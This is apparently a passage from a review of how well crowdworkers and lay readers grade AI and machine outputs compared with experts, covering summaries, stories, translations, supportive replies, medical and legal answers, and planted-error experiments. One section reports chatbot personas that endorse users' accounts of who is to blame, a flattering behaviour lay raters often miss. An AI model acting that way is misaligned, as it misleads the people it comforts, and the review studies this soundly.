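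The workers' scores were also noisy. Two workers scoring the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. Differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the workers' scores, and differences between the systems accounted for 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%. The experts were not very consistent either. Some systems produced identical summaries, and an expert who scored the same summary twice gave it the same score only 53% of the time, though most differences were a single point.

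The groups differed in more than expertise. The workers never saw the news articles and judged content using two summaries written by experts. Each expert scored every system on a topic, whereas the average worker scored only about five summaries in total and so had little chance to develop a consistent standard.

### Crowdworkers and English teachers on the same stories

By 2020, crowdsourced scores were a common way to evaluate generated stories, puns and other open-ended text. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that had used Mechanical Turk for this purpose. Of these, 24 used a 5-point scale, and 19 of those labelled only the ends of the scale. The papers most often used three workers per item, but 14 didn't report the number. Thirty-two papers didn't report the workers' qualifications,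 and 35 didn't report their pay. All the text was in English, yet only 11 papers mentioned a language test or restricted the task to English-speaking countries.

The researchers then tested the most common design. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a Reddit user, and had GPT-2 write stories from the same prompts. GPT-2 is a 2019 model from OpenAI, far weaker than current ones. They cut all the stories to 150 words or fewer. Three workers rated each story for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, from 1 ("lowest") to 5 ("highest"). The instructions for each quality were a single question, such as "How enjoyable do you find the story fragment?"

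The researchers ran the task on three different days, using the same human-written stories each time but new workers who had passed the same filters. Krippendorff's alpha for grammar was 0.21 on the first day, −0.03 on the second and 0.18 on the third. For coherence it was 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13.

Other workers rated the GPT-2 stories, and three English teachers rated both sets. The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored on average.

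| Graders | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story (range over three days) | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Workers who saw both kinds side by side | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences, so the lack of a gap for grammar is unsurprising. But its stories often wandered away from the prompt, and the teachers noticed this far more than the workers who saw one kind of story. Among those workers, GPT-2 was significantly worse on coherence and relevance when compared with the first day's ratings, but only on coherence when compared with the third day's.

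Workers noticed the difference between human and GPT-2 stories when they saw one of each together. They had passed the same filters and used the same scale as the workers who missed it, so a lack of expertise cannot explain the earlier result. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who read one incoherent story after another rate more generously. A worker who also sees a human story can tell what a 2 for relevance looks like.

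Agreement between workers was still low, with alphas between −0.04 and 0.20. Averages of 600 ratings were enough to distinguish the two kinds of story, but three workers' ratings of a single story were unreliable. A crowd can therefore be good enough to compare two systems even if it can't reliably identify which stories are bad.

The teachers' alphas were not much better than the workers'. For the grammar of human stories, the teachers' alpha was 0.19, slightly below the workers' 0.21 on the first day, even though all three teachers gave the same score to 35.5% of the stories and all three workers did so for only 15.5%. The teachers' scores averaged 4.5 out of 5, and as with the Danish annotators, scores clustered near the top of the scale raise the agreement expected by chance, which lowers alpha. The teachers agreed most on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, with an alpha of 0.54.

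Part of the teachers' advantage came from the study's design. The same three teachers rated 200 human stories and, a week later, 200 by GPT-2, so they already had a standard in mind when they started on GPT-2's. The workers who rated GPT-2's stories had not taken part in the earlier tasks. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most workers rated only one or two.

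Even the teachers found GPT-2's stories hard to rate. They did not know that a machine had written them, and spent time trying to work out what the author meant. Their average time per story rose from 70 to 87 seconds, while the workers' fell from 135 to 92. The teachers found coherence easy to rate in human stories but the hardest quality to rate in GPT-2's. They also asked for a standard rubric.

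Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 of the stories on which they had disagreed most. About 20% of the disagreements were lapses that disappeared when they rated the stories again. Some of the others came from knowledge that only one teacher had, or from the instructions. For example, one teacher marked slang down as bad grammar, and the other accepted it because it suited the prompt. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and they still disagreed on the rest because they differed in how strict they were.

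Three certified teachers hired through the freelance site Upwork also rated the human-written stories higher on everything but grammar. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowdworkers, $187.50 with the original teachers and $262.50 with the Upwork teachers.

### Effort and filters

Some crowdworkers hardly read the text. Amazon's timings can overstate the time spent on each task, because a worker can open many tasks at once and leave them running. Karpinska and colleagues therefore measured the time between submissions. Amazon's figure for one worker was 360 seconds per story, but the real average was 22 seconds and the median was 13. To finish in 13 seconds, the worker would have had to read about ten words a second, even with no time spent choosing the four ratings.

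The researchers discarded the ratings of everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds. This removed 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. On the second day, the filter raised the average coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The grammar rating rose only from 3.86 to 4.04, well below the teachers' 4.50. Careless work therefore seems to explain most of that day's gap on coherence but less of the one on grammar. These averages cover only human stories, so they don't show whether careful workers would have distinguished them from GPT-2's.

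The usual filters on Mechanical Turk did little to keep such workers out. Alpha for grammar was 0.05 among workers required to have an approval rate above 90% and 1,000 accepted tasks, compared with 0.08 among workers with no filter. Raising the requirements to 99% and 10,000 tasks still left 35% of ratings from workers under the 40-second limit. Approval rates carry little information because employers rarely reject work, and an estimated 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or more.

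Restricting the task to workers in English-speaking countries helped more, raising alpha for grammar to 0.21. Workers from other countries gave the human stories an average of 3.45 for coherence, lower than the 3.82 that workers in English-speaking countries gave GPT-2's stories. Comparing those two averages would suggest that GPT-2 wrote more coherent stories than people did.

Gillick and Liu rejected every summary rating that took less than 25 seconds, nearly 30% of the total. Many of the workers who submitted these ratings had given every summary a 10. Paying 10 cents per task instead of 7 led to more rejections, perhaps because it attracted people who wanted to earn money quickly.

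Snow and colleagues kept all their workers but gave more weight to those who did well on items with expert labels. Workers who answered at random got no weight, and the answers of those who were usually wrong were counted in reverse. This raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on the event-ordering task. Unlike a time limit, the method detects workers who try hard and still get the answers wrong. However, it needs expert labels for some items, and those items must be as difficult as the rest.

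### Translation rankings

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) offers a cleaner test of expertise, because crowdworkers and professional translators used the same scale. The study took ten sets of English–German translations and ten of Chinese–English from a 2020 competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For each language pair, two or three of the ten sets were by human translators. Crowdworkers and professionals rated every segment, usually a sentence, from 0 ("nonsense") to 6 ("perfect").

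Another team of professionals highlighted each error and classified it by type and severity instead of giving a score. They used a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) in which most major errors carried a penalty of 5 points, most minor ones 1 point, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25 points.

Ten systems make 45 pairs, and we can count how often two methods agree on which system in a pair is better:

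| Compared with professional error marking | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals using the 0-to-6 scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 (one tie) |
| Crowdworkers using the 0-to-6 scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |

Guessing would give 22 or 23. The crowdworkers therefore did well on English–German and little better than chance on Chinese–English, where they ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translators seventh. The professionals ranked every human translator above every machine in both language pairs, whether they scored segments or marked errors.

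Each segment had one rating from the crowd and three from professionals, so noise may partly explain how the crowdworkers ranked the systems. But noise would not bring the systems' average scores closer together. In English–German, the best and worst systems were 0.46 points apart in the crowd's ratings and 1.84 points apart in the professionals'. Missing most of the errors would shrink the gap, because raters would then give good and bad translations similar scores.

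The crowd also seems to have favoured literal translations. One of the human translations into German was a deliberately free paraphrase by linguists. The professionals ranked it third, behind the other two human translations, while the crowd ranked it fifth. WMT's own evaluation, by researchers and translators, had ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues suggest that literal translations are easier to rate, and that having to point to an error stops graders from penalising a translation just for being free.

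Professionals ranked the systems nearly the same way with a vague scale as with detailed error marking, so the scale was not the main reason the crowd's ranking differed. The choice of method mattered more for individual segments, where the professionals' two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. A simple scale may be enough for experts to rank translation systems, but it is less reliable for identifying which sentences are wrong.

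Older studies had supported using crowdworkers to evaluate translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that those studies used weaker systems and may not apply to modern ones. Early systems often produced sentences that anyone could see were broken, but as the systems improved, the remaining errors became harder for crowdworkers to see.

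### Time and training in recent translation studies

Two studies from 2026 help separate effort from expertise. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two new groups grade English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition, including some by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. One group consisted of in-house evaluators, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English and were not required to have translation experience. The other consisted of 13 professional translators.

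| Graders | Median time per translation | Errors marked | Major errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The in-house evaluators used the same method as WMT's annotators, with some added examples of major and minor errors, and marked five times as many errors. Most of that difference probably comes from time and care. The in-house evaluators also marked almost as many major errors as the professionals did, so the extra errors the professionals marked were mostly minor. The professionals spent more than twice as long, earned twice as much per hour and used a more detailed form, so we can't tell how much of the remaining difference came from their training. The counts also don't show how many of the marked errors were real.

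Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, checked the errors untrained evaluators marked in 600 newer English–Russian translations against the errors experts marked. This time, both groups filled in the same form.

| Graders | Share of an expert's errors that they also marked | The same for severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 47% | 65% |
| Untrained evaluators who saw translations side by side | 39% | 56% |
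| Untrained evaluators who saw one translation at a time | 32% | 50% |
| WMT's annotators | 12% | 27% |

The experts also saw the translations side by side, so training accounts for at most 7.5 points of the difference in the middle column, and possibly less if the experts took longer. The untrained evaluators did another 7.5 points worse when they saw one translation at a time. For people who already know both languages well, the way researchers present the translations can therefore matter as much as professional training. When the untrained evaluators marked an error, their marking matched an expert's about as often as another expert's did, so they weren't marking errors indiscriminately.

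Even the experts found fewer than half of each other's errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between human annotators falls sharply when they mark detailed errors or when one of the languages has few resources. Two experts can agree that a translation is poor but mark different words as wrong, so their overall verdict can still be useful when their agreement on individual errors is low.

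People who know the language can still score translations inconsistently. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) reports an evaluation of 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. A linguist and a native researcher rated them from 1 to 5 and agreed with a kappa of 0.67. An untrained native speaker agreed with the linguist much less, with a kappa of 0.13 for meaning and 0.11 for fluency. The paper attributes this to different interpretations of the scale. That is plausible, since the speaker knew the language, but with only one untrained grader the cause could equally be personal taste or carelessness.

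### Differences in taste

Disagreement between lay readers and experts is harder to interpret when the text is fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer ones. Then 28 readers with MFA training and 516 other college-educated readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

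When the models worked from instructions and examples, the two groups had opposite preferences on writing quality. Based on the published odds, the MFA readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. Agreement within each group, measured by kappa, was 0.41 for the MFA readers and 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers' agreement on any one pair of passages was therefore close to random, but there were enough of them to show a clear, modest preference for AI writing overall.

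The MFA readers included the people who had written the human passages, although nobody judged their own. They may have favoured the style they had learned. But when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works, the MFA readers preferred the AI passages too, choosing them 58% of the time for writing quality, compared with 70% for the general readers. Fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés that the MFA readers disliked and the general readers didn't seem to mind.

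The general readers may have missed the clichés (a low s in the earlier model), or noticed them and not cared (a low w). Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that readers value different things. They combined five collections of human and AI stories, 1,471 in all, with ratings from 101 people. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model that used 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in mood, to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer. The readers fell into two clusters. The mostly non-expert cluster gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the mostly expert cluster gave more weight to the development of themes and to emotional shifts.

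If that is right, a lay reader's preference for an AI story is valid evidence of what lay readers like, and is a mistake only if the researchers wanted to know what critics would think. However, the experts and non-experts in these collections mostly read different stories and used different scales, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the studies.

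## Experiments comparing non-experts with experts in specialist fields

Some researchers specialise in studying how people comfort each other, although doing it seems to need no special training. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of three such experts with those of crowdworkers on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. People wrote all the supportive replies, but the same questions apply to replies from a chatbot.

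The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions about the replies, for a total of 21 questions. The experts and the crowdworkers, most of whom had little or no training in the method, answered the same questions on the same scales. Across the questions, median agreement between pairs of experts, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.58. Median agreement between the crowd's average scores and the experts' median scores was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but 0.33 is the median of the values it reports for each question.) The crowd scored the replies higher than the experts did on 18 of the 21 questions.

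The table shows nine of the questions, in order of how well the experts agreed with each other.

| Does the reply... | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|
| give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| shift the focus to the supporter? | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 |
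| dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| communicate an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| use clear and accurate language? | 0.28 | 0.35 |

### Questions that divided the experts

The experts agreed most about behaviour visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice, and much less about whether a reply showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues explain that judging understanding requires graders to guess at intentions, which a transcript doesn't contain, and that the definitions were too loose to settle borderline cases.

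One expert can account for much of a low agreement figure. Two of the experts agreed with a kappa of 0.62 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. With a different third expert, the median might have been much higher. If nearly every reply was easy to read, the low figure for clear language may be partly an artefact, like the Danish annotators' kappa.

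Six of the 21 questions were also close to duplicates. They asked whether a reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen, and the experts' answers to them overlapped heavily. Without those six, the gap narrows a little, with 0.53 for the experts and 0.34 for the crowd.

### What explains the crowd's scores

Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Anyone can see whether a reply contains practical advice, yet the crowd's kappa with the experts on that question was 0.34, compared with 0.77 among the experts. The crowd could have rated carelessly, or it could have given consistently higher scores, which weighted kappa counts as disagreement.

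Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training crowdworkers nor averaging their scores closes the gap with experts, but their figures on training are less clear. The only crowdworkers with substantial preparation, up to an hour of it, graded replies to mental health posts on Reddit. On the three questions for those replies, their kappas with the experts average 0.53, the same as the experts' kappas with each other. This comparison slightly favors the crowdworkers, because they were compared with the median of three experts, which is more stable than a single expert's score. Still, they fell short of the experts on only one question, about exploring the person's feelings.

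Expertise seems to matter more for recognising dismissive replies. In one conversation, a supporter answered a complaint with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions, another that it encouraged them to say more, and a third that it showed understanding. Only one other crowdworker called it dismissive.

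In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison is a little unfair to the crowdworkers, because up to eleven of them rated each of these conversations, which gave more chances for one of them to give a stray answer. But it suggests that the experts mostly disagreed about degree, while crowdworkers could disagree about whether a reply was supportive at all.

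### Noticing when a reply takes the user's side

A chatbot can comfort people by agreeing with them, which isn't always good for them. A warm reply might confirm a user's belief that a friend's silence was deliberate cruelty, when the friend was only busy. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay raters notice this. Their rubric divides supportive behaviour into three groups:

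- Soothe, which covers comfort and reassurance
- Reframe, which covers offering another way to see the situation
- Endorse, which covers agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who is to blame

GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice, replying to each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. In the paper's third study, 94 US adults rated 90 of these responses using a simplified version of the rubric, with about three people rating each one. They marked whether each of nine behaviours was present and, if so, how strong it was. Two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme had independently coded 60 of the same responses.

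| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of a single lay rater (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between lay and expert averages (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Sensitivity of the lay majority vote | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Specificity of the lay majority vote | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 cases (60%) where both experts had marked endorsement as present. Because the experts agreed on them, these were probably among the clearer cases. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 42% to 75%.

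Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot, but the sensitivities and specificities suggest that the lay raters could tell present from absent about equally well in all three groups. They flagged 60% of the real cases of endorsement and 14% of the cases where both experts said it was absent, a difference of 46 percentage points. The difference was 45 points for Soothe and 47 for Reframe. The raters needed more evidence to call something endorsement than to call it soothing. Showing them examples of borderline endorsement might partly correct this without clinical training.

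Individual lay ratings of endorsement were nearly useless, though, with a reliability of 0.08. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 46 lay raters for endorsement and about ten for Soothe. The experts also found endorsement hard to rate, and the lay average agreed with the expert average (0.41) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.40).

The lay raters also gave the three personas similar helpfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 4 (2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist). These ratings alone would not show a developer how the personas differed. In the full set of about 9,000 responses, which two LLM judges had scored, the friend endorsed users' views more and reframed them less, while the therapist did the reverse.

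The lay raters were not necessarily wrong about helpfulness. Nobody had told them to count endorsement against a response, and endorsement is sometimes appropriate, such as when someone really has mistreated the user. In terms of the earlier model, they may have seen the endorsement but given it little weight. The persona differences were also modest. Friend responses endorsed the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than therapist responses, which might be too little to change an overall impression.

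### Physicians and laypeople on medical answers

Few people can check medical advice. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten laypeople grade answers to 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Three models from 2025 answered each question, so everyone graded 90 answers without knowing which model had written each one.

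The two groups scored different qualities on 1-to-5 scales. The physicians scored logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The laypeople scored how actionable, easy to understand and trustworthy the answers were.

| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Actionability (laypeople) | Ease of understanding (laypeople) | Trustworthiness (laypeople) |
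|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.36 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.87 | 4.03 | 3.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.83 |

Afolabi and colleagues report that the physicians separated the models clearly and the laypeople hardly did. This is true of trustworthiness, where the best and worst models were only 0.15 points apart. But the laypeople's scores for actionability spread over 0.71 points, more than the physicians' scores for accuracy, and put the models in the same order. Their scores for ease of understanding put the models in the opposite order, perhaps because more complete answers are harder to read. (The researchers capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have cost it some completeness.)

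The paper also correlates the two groups' scores answer by answer. The correlation between lay trust and medical accuracy was 0.47 for Gemini's answers, 0.12 for Claude's and 0.03 for ChatGPT's. These are rough estimates because there were only 30 answers per model, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.03 runs from about −0.33 to 0.39. Of the paper's 45 such correlations, eight are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce two or three, so the groups' scores are probably related in some cases, but any one of the eight could be due to chance.

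Noise also limits how high the correlations can go. The average scores of five physicians had a reliability of 0.49, and those of ten laypeople 0.50, so the observed correlation would be only about 0.5 even if laypeople's trust followed medical accuracy perfectly. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.16 for a single physician and about 0.09 for a single layperson.

The correlations can show whether laypeople tended to trust the answers that physicians considered accurate, but not whether laypeople can judge accuracy, because nobody asked them to. The lay survey defined trustworthiness as "Does it sound reliable and believable?" The warfarin answer sounds both, so 5 would be a correct rating. To find out how many medical errors laypeople miss, researchers would have to ask both groups about accuracy.

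### Code, politics, law and finance

People who grade code can run it instead of judging it only by how it reads. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected votes from users who compared code written by two models. Two programmers with more than five years' experience then ran the code from 470 of these conversations and cast their own votes.

| Who voted | Same vote | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First expert and the users | 80.4% | 0.61 |
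| Second expert and the users | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 |

The users agreed with the experts as much as the experts agreed with each other. This may be partly because people who bring coding tasks to such a platform often know how to program, which makes this a weak test of lay graders. But running a program also gives everyone the same evidence about whether it works. The paper attributes the remaining disagreements mainly to people testing the programs in different ways.

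In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Three PhD students trained in political science and 165 crowdworkers applied the same written rules. The crowdworkers agreed with the PhD students substantially less than recent language models did, and those models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The result may not carry over to ratings of AI answers, because people wrote the texts and the tasks were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a text concerns a given topic.

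Nakamura and colleagues expected a gap between crowdworkers and PhD students because crowdworkers have less reason to pay attention. But the crowdworkers disagreed most about the same texts that divided the PhD students. Carelessness alone wouldn't produce that pattern, since careless graders make mistakes on easy texts too. Some of the crowdworkers' disagreement therefore came from texts or rules that were ambiguous to both groups.

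In law, laypeople's preferences alone are weak evidence of the quality of advice. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) asked laypeople how willing they would be to act on advice about traffic, planning and property law. Some of the advice came from UK lawyers and some from GPT-4o, and the laypeople were more willing to act on GPT-4o's. They may have been right, since lawyers can write badly or give poor advice, but we can't tell without lawyers grading the same answers.

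Non-experts can grade legal answers consistently when they have the right answer in front of them. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's authors, who had no specialist legal training, graded a model's answers to questions about statutes. They had the official answer to each question and the relevant legal documents, and their grades agreed with a kappa of 0.88. Both graders could have misread an official answer in the same way, so a lawyer might still have corrected some of their grades.

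Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote the same financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum. The facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning stayed the same, so an expert who judged only the substance should have scored all three versions alike. The 285 lay graders, all US adults, rated the planner-style version above the AI-style one on nine of ten qualities, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. They thought the planner-style version was less likely to cause financial harm.

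No financial planners graded the advice, and the style might have changed their grades too. Style can affect real risk, because readers may misunderstand a badly explained recommendation. But the laypeople also thought the planner's version came from a more knowledgeable source, although it contained the same knowledge.

### How much experts disagree

Specialists also disagree with each other, so a layperson who disagrees with one specialist may agree with another. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, measured disagreement among specialists for a chatbot that answers pregnancy questions in India. Three medical professionals with experience in maternal health graded 59 answers from 1 (best) to 3, with one to three of them grading each answer.

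| Quality | Weighted kappa between pairs of experts | Average distance between an expert's score and the others' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.27 points |
| Fit with local language and culture | 0.37 | 0.27 points |
| Communication quality | 0.14 | 0.41 points |

These kappas look poor for specialists, partly because most of the answers were good. The average correctness score was 1.32, and only two of the 59 answers had serious correctness problems. A kappa of 0.45 therefore doesn't show that the experts would disagree about a dangerous answer. But the experts' scores for communication quality were also further apart in points, so the lower kappa there reflects a real difference of opinion about what counts as clear writing or a suitable tone.

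This type of weighted kappa is close to an intraclass correlation, so we can treat it roughly as the reliability of a single expert. Averaging the grades of five experts would then give a reliability of 0.8 for correctness. Reaching the same reliability for communication quality would take about 25 experts.

The same figures limit what a comparison with one expert can show. If a layperson always gave the average score of a very large panel of these experts, their scores would correlate with a single expert's at about 0.67 for correctness (the square root of 0.45) and 0.37 for communication quality. Someone who didn't know how noisy one expert's scores are could easily take 0.37 as proof that laypeople can't judge communication.

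An expert's grade may still be worth more than a layperson's. Averaging several experts' grades largely cancels out differences in how strict they are or how they weight criteria. But if the experts in the empathy study are right, the crowd's scores are higher mostly because of bias, which adding more crowdworkers would not remove.

The two answers with serious problems in the maternal health study show what experts add. Both answered questions that lacked important details. One answer treated a fetus's slow growth as possibly normal without stressing that a doctor should investigate. The other reassured the user by assuming how far along the pregnancy was. A layperson would probably have found both answers helpful, since nothing in the wording looks wrong.

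Experts can also agree closely. In *LP-Eval* (2026), two legal experts used a structured rubric to grade AI-written legal propositions (short statements of law based on court decisions). Their agreement (AC1) was 0.94, although a batch of mostly good propositions could account for part of that.

### When an expert panel is a fair reference

Researchers often treat an expert panel's scores as the truth and count any non-expert disagreement as a mistake. Whether that is reasonable depends first on what the graders are asked to judge. A cardiologist's training helps directly in judging whether a patient should double her warfarin dose, but much less in judging whether she found the AI's answer comforting.

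On six questions about how a reply would make someone feel, the empathy study compared crowd and expert scores with the answers of the people who had received the replies. The crowd agreed with the recipients better (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the recipients were both being polite, which would make their generous scores look alike. That may be true, but an expert has no obvious authority to overrule a person's own report of whether they felt understood.

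In *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), 19 users of a diary app for people affected by cancer rated the tone of AI-written lifestyle advice 4.32 out of 5 on average, while six experts from a cancer information service rated it 3.73. However, each user graded advice about their own diary, while the experts graded a random sample and couldn't see the diaries. The difference in scores could therefore come from the advice each group graded or from what each group knew about it.

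Experts also need to know the right subject. Clinicians had agreed poorly in earlier evaluations by Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, possibly because they came from different specialties. For *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the group therefore recruited only headache specialists. Afolabi and colleagues' panel, mostly doctors still in specialist training, came from general practice, dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics, and at least one of the questions concerned gynaecological symptoms. A radiologist knows far more about such symptoms than most people do, but isn't the doctor a patient would choose to ask. This mismatch may help explain why a single physician's scores were so unreliable.

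Experts from one narrow field can share tastes as well as knowledge. Each of the ten headache specialists wrote one summary of research, then graded other people's summaries alongside three AI versions without being told who had written them. They preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 comparisons and correctly identified it in 32. Choosing at random would give 12 or 13 for each. They may have preferred the human summaries because they were better, or because they read like their colleagues' work. Their scores for correctness slightly favour the second explanation, because the best AI summaries averaged 9.12 out of 10 and the human ones 9.14.

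Agreement is better evidence when experts reach it independently. In the empathy study, all three experts co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another. In the maternal health study, the experts came from organisations that had helped develop the chatbot. Experts with such ties may share assumptions that outsiders would question, though this doesn't show that their grades were wrong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) describes how this can happen in qualitative coding, in which researchers tag passages of text with themes. Two coders sometimes agreed reliably because both applied a theme too rarely, as judged by an independent expert who didn't know who had done the coding.

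That independent expert was also only one person, which makes for a weak reference. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) compared 24 linguistics students with one senior linguist. All of them classified sentences from TED talks by whether the speaker was expressing a feeling, judging a person or evaluating a thing. The students had a semester of training but didn't reach high agreement. The linguist's labels served as the gold standard, although such labels depend heavily on interpretation. With only one linguist, we can't tell whether a student who disagreed made a mistake or whether the sentence would also have divided two professionals.

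Chi and colleagues handled disagreement between experts by counting a behaviour as present only if both experts had marked it, and as absent only if neither had. Cases where the experts split didn't count for or against the lay raters. This makes the reference more trustworthy but removes the hardest cases, so lay raters may look better than they would on the full set. Researchers who use this method can report how many cases they set aside. If the experts split on a large share of cases, the panel can still identify clear successes and failures, but its scores for the rest are matters of opinion.

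## Experiments on what sways graders who cannot check the content

When two groups of graders score the same answers differently, the cause is hard to identify because the groups may differ in knowledge, effort, taste or pay. Experimenters can avoid this problem by keeping the graders the same and changing one feature of the answers. If two versions of the warfarin answer differ only in whether they recommend a double dose, any difference in their average scores comes from the advice. That difference measures how much correctness counts in the score (w × s in the earlier model). Changing only the tone measures how much a visible quality counts. Real experiments rarely change only one feature, because a model that rewrites an answer in a new tone often changes its content too.

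### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Six answers were about 100 words long and six were about 50. In each set of six, one was correct, three contained factual errors, and two contained mistakes typical of someone learning English. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while the major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. The researchers checked every answer and edited those that didn't fit the design.

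The graders, 377 crowdworkers and 20 experts, chose the better of two answers or called a tie. The crowdworkers judged all 5,280 comparisons, and the experts judged a sample of 200. The table gives the results as Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, everyone starts at 1000 and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Answer | Crowd rating (rank) | Expert rating (rank) |
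|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 (1) | 1162 (1) |
| Long, one minor factual error | 1074 (2) | 1137 (3) |
| Long, spelling mistakes | 1041 (3) | 1138 (2) |
| Long, several minor factual errors | 1032 (4) | 1024 (6) |
| Long, several major factual errors | 1025 (5) | 892 (9) |
| Long, grammatical mistakes | 1015 (6) | 1108 (4) |
| Short, one minor factual error | 1002 (7) | 964 (8) |
| Short, correct | 970 (8) | 1029 (5) |
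| Short, several minor factual errors | 952 (9) | 873 (10) |
| Short, spelling mistakes | 941 (10) | 986 (7) |
| Short, several major factual errors | 937 (11) | 832 (12) |
| Short, grammatical mistakes | 921 (12) | 855 (11) |

The crowd ranked every long answer above every short one. Major factual errors lowered a long answer's score with the crowd by 66 points, less than grammatical mistakes (76) or halving its length (121). With the experts, major errors lowered the score by 270 points and grammatical mistakes by 54. But the experts also favored length, and scored the correct answer 133 points lower when it was short.

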